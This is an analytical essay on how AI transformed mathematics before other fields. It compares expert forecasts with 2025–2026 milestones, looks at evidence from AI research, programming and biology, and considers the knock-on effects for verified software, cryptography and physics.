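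AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the date for AI beating people at every task at 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 forecast. The 2023 survey put it at 2047, and the latest one, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, put it at 2042. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

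Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, made more specific forecasts about mathematics. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They wanted a near-term question on which they disagreed, and settled on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In a LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%.

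### How the forecasts turned out

AI reached gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, since he had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had found the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. This is weak evidence for sudden jumps, because Christiano could have been right that progress was steady but wrong about how far it had got.

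The survey forecasts were off by much more. AI systems solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam competition nine and a half years after the first survey, compared with a forecast of 34 years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three years after the 2023 survey, compared with a forecast of 27. The question in that survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", which OpenAI says its agents did. The Riemann proof would not qualify, because Alpöge guided Claude. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by October 2026 AI-generated work had led to claimed breakthroughs related to four of the Millennium problems within a month, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

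It is less clear whether AI has reached the milestone about publishable theorems. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the AI disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation". But one such proof doesn't show that AI can produce them routinely, and the 2016 question also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, which nobody has reported it doing for a major result.

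AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks showed no general tendency to be too late. The researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023, and Levermore (2023) counted ten. On individual tasks, however, their forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened, was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50% and 0 for a perfect forecaster.

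*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had predicted even slower progress, and company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. This conclusion suits Todd, who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, although he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

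A general acceleration can explain why mathematics changed early, but not why it overtook other fields. If everything had sped up equally, the milestones would have arrived in the order the researchers expected, with mathematics last.

Even people who worked on AI for mathematics didn't see how close the large results were. In May 2026, six months before the Riemann proof appeared, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said he hoped AI and mathematicians would jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Models could then write proofs of three or four pages at most, and Luong said a hundred pages was beyond them.

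### AI research and programming

No single test compares progress across all these fields. The best-known measure of AI progress comes from the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that this measure mainly covers software and research engineering. Other comparisons rely only on company figures and a few small studies.

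Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies benefit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to produce its ratings. But if the figures are roughly right, AI research was changing about as fast as mathematics in 2026.

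An outside test had less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

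First Proof is the closest equivalent in mathematics, since it also used unpublished questions and expert judges, and AI systems solved seven of its ten problems. But two failures are weak evidence of a difference between fields. If seven of these twelve projects were bound to succeed and the field had no effect on which ones, both AI projects would still be among the five failures about 15% of the time.

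The tasks also differed. First Proof supplied a precise question, while the agents in the other test had to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. Provers might do as badly as those agents if someone asked them for an interesting piece of mathematics instead of a proof.

AI changed programmers' daily work before it changed most mathematicians'. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. If "transformed" means that people do different work, programming was arguably transformed before mathematics.

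In software, however, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, then coding was very roughly 36% of the work behind a release. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and finding users, none of which needs a laboratory. Similarly, AI can write more mathematics manuscripts than people read.

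### Biology

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude's contribution came after people had done years of slow work.

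OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about how much it relied on earlier human work. But anyone with a large enough computer could check whether the theorem was true, whereas confirming what an enzyme does requires more experiments.

The best-controlled laboratory evidence concerns beginners. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About 5% of those with language models completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the result may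 be out of date.

A beginner in mathematics can get much further. In April 2026 Liam Price, who had not been to university, used ChatGPT at home to solve a problem Erdős posed in 1966. His collaborator, an undergraduate, then had a company's software check the proof in Lean. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting". Price is one success among an unknown number of amateurs, so this isn't a fair comparison with a randomized trial. But ChatGPT could do his whole task, whereas the beginners in the laboratory still had to keep cells alive themselves.

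Biology also had a major success before mathematics did. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins in a blind contest, in many cases about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, in the same year that the company's provers fell one point short of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaFold's success is a serious problem for the claim that mathematics was the first science AI transformed. AlphaFold transformed only one task and left most of biology as slow as before, but structural biologists might not accept that as a reason to put mathematics first.

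Many people expect more such successes soon. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so this forecast is mostly about fields that depend on experiments. Anthropic's staff know more about its models than the public does, but they have more reason to be optimistic.

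### Why the fields changed in this order

| Field | Physical steps | How people can check a result | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost none | Exactly, if the proof is formal | AI has solved famous problems |
| Programming | Almost none | With tests, which miss some faults | AI writes most of the code at one AI company |
| AI research | Few, but experiments need a lot of computing | With scores for models, but not for ideas | Agents do the engineering, with weaker results on open-ended questions |
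| Predicting protein shapes | Many, but people had done them in advance | Against measured shapes | Major success in 2020 |
| Laboratory biology | Many | With more experiments | One disputed discovery, and no clear help for beginners from 2025 models |

Physical bottlenecks explain well why laboratory biology is behind, but they don't explain the order of the other fields. Philosophy, for example, needs no laboratory and has nothing comparable to the results in mathematics. AlphaFold also shows that a field with many physical steps can change early if people have already done the measurements. Its developers could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

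How easily results can be checked explains more of the pattern. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with measured protein shapes, and programmers can run tests. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the agents managed the engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, but failed at tasks that required judging what the results meant. The success of systems that wrote proofs in prose at the 2025 olympiad also fits this explanation, if problems with known answers helped to train them.

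AI companies also chose to work on mathematics. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 mathematical problems and reportedly spent about $15 million on Navier–Stokes. If it had spent as much on theoretical chemistry, that field might now look like the first to change. The companies chose mathematics partly because its results can be checked and the work involves no physical steps. A famous theorem makes a better advertisement than an enzyme, because critics can't easily dispute a result that has passed several independent checkers.

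AI drug discovery helps separate these explanations because it is well funded but still needs experiments. Investors have put billions of dollars into it since the 2010s, yet new drugs still spend years in clinical trials. This suggests that attention alone can't make a laboratory science keep up with mathematics. Attention probably did affect the timing, and without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, some of the famous problems might have stayed open for a few more years.

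### Verified software

Faster mathematics could also speed up other fields, most directly software. A program is a mathematical object, so people can prove that it meets its specification for every possible input. In 2009 a team in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 work-years, about as much work as Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

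Some verified software is already in everyday use. Chrome and Firefox, for example, both contain cryptographic code that researchers have proved correct. They did this before AI could write long formal proofs, so these examples show that verified software is useful, but not that AI has made it common.

If agents can shorten these proofs as much as they shortened the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, many more programs could be verified. The main difficulty would then be getting the specification right. Suppose a company proves that its payment program never charges a customer twice, but the specification doesn't mention refunds. The proof would be valid, and customers could still lose money. Mathematicians have the same problem with formal statements. But the Riemann hypothesis is short and has stayed the same since 1859, whereas companies often change what they want from their software.

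### Cryptography and algorithms

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not break encryption. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. The hypothesis concerns how evenly primes are spread, and knowing that doesn't reveal the factors. An attacker could also have assumed the hypothesis was true before it was proved, and a method that relied on it would have worked just as well.

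The proof is more relevant to testing whether a number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test that is always right if a generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, and Alpöge also claims to have proved a hypothesis of this kind. Eric Bach later showed that the test only needs to be run with every whole number up to 2(ln *n*)², where *n* is the number being tested and ln is the natural logarithm. For a prime of the size used in RSA, with 1,024 binary digits, ln *n* is about 710, so this takes about a million trials.

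In practice, programs run a few dozen trials with random numbers. Each trial has at least a three in four chance of detecting a number that isn't prime, so the chance that such a number passes 40 trials is less than 1 in 10²⁴. A different test, known since 2002, is fast in theory and needs no unproved hypothesis. So although Alpöge's result would make Miller's test certain, it gives nobody a reason to change their software.

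OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could matter more, if it is correct. Hindustan Times reports that the hypothesis has implications for computational biology and databases. One example is comparing two DNA sequences by finding the fewest changes that turn one into the other. The standard method fills in a table with a cell for every pair of positions, or a trillion cells for two sequences of a million letters each. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a much faster exact method would contradict a stronger version of the hypothesis.

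If the original hypothesis is false, the stronger version is false too, and biologists lose one reason to think they are stuck with the slow method. That alone doesn't give them a faster one. Backurs and Indyk showed that a fast way to compare sequences would give a fast way to solve certain logic puzzles, but their argument doesn't work in reverse. OpenAI says only that the disproof "re-opens questions" about speed.

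The possible threat to encryption is similarly remote. An attacker can turn the search for a secret key into a puzzle of yes-or-no choices. Suppose, for illustration, that the puzzle for a 128-bit key has 30,000 choices. A method that takes *c*^30,000 steps is faster than trying every key only if *c* is below about 1.003, and the best earlier methods had a *c* of about 1.31. A disproof means that methods exist with *c* as close to 1 as we like, but each could have a fixed overhead too large for practical use.

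AI has already produced some algorithms with practical uses. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one of the programs used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve did this by finding a better way to split the multiplication of large tables of numbers into smaller pieces. The speedup did not depend on its more famous mathematical result, a way to multiply certain small tables with 48 multiplications instead of 49. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions that another system found new rules for packing items into containers as they arrive, a problem that comes up in storage and transport.

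### Physics and work that waits for experiments

Physicists may gain less from solutions to famous mathematical problems than the problems' names suggest. According to Hindustan Times, many physicists see little relevance in whether Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense, because its predictions already match experiments. A proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up doesn't change how air flows over a wing. AI may help physicists more with ordinary calculations. Burtsev and colleagues report that researchers already use it to find hidden patterns and exact formulae in theoretical physics. Physicists still need experiments to choose between theories that make different predictions.

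Mathematics can sometimes make experiments shorter. Between 2004 and 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed how to reconstruct many images from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. An MRI scanner takes its measurements one after another, so taking fewer shortens the scan. American regulators approved commercial versions of the method in 2017, more than ten years after the theorems. Even if an AI system had found the theorems in an afternoon, patients would still have had to wait for engineers to build the software and for doctors to test it.

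No one has yet reported that the AI results of 2026 saved time in a laboratory like this. Such benefits can take decades to appear. Burtsev and colleagues note that patterns the program Graffiti found in networks later proved useful to chemists, who treat molecules as networks of atoms. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* predicts that future AI scientists will work with AI mathematicians, which should speed up the calculations behind an experiment. But if calculations take up 5% of a year-long project in cell biology, doing them instantly would save less than three weeks, unless the calculations also showed that some experiments were unnecessary.
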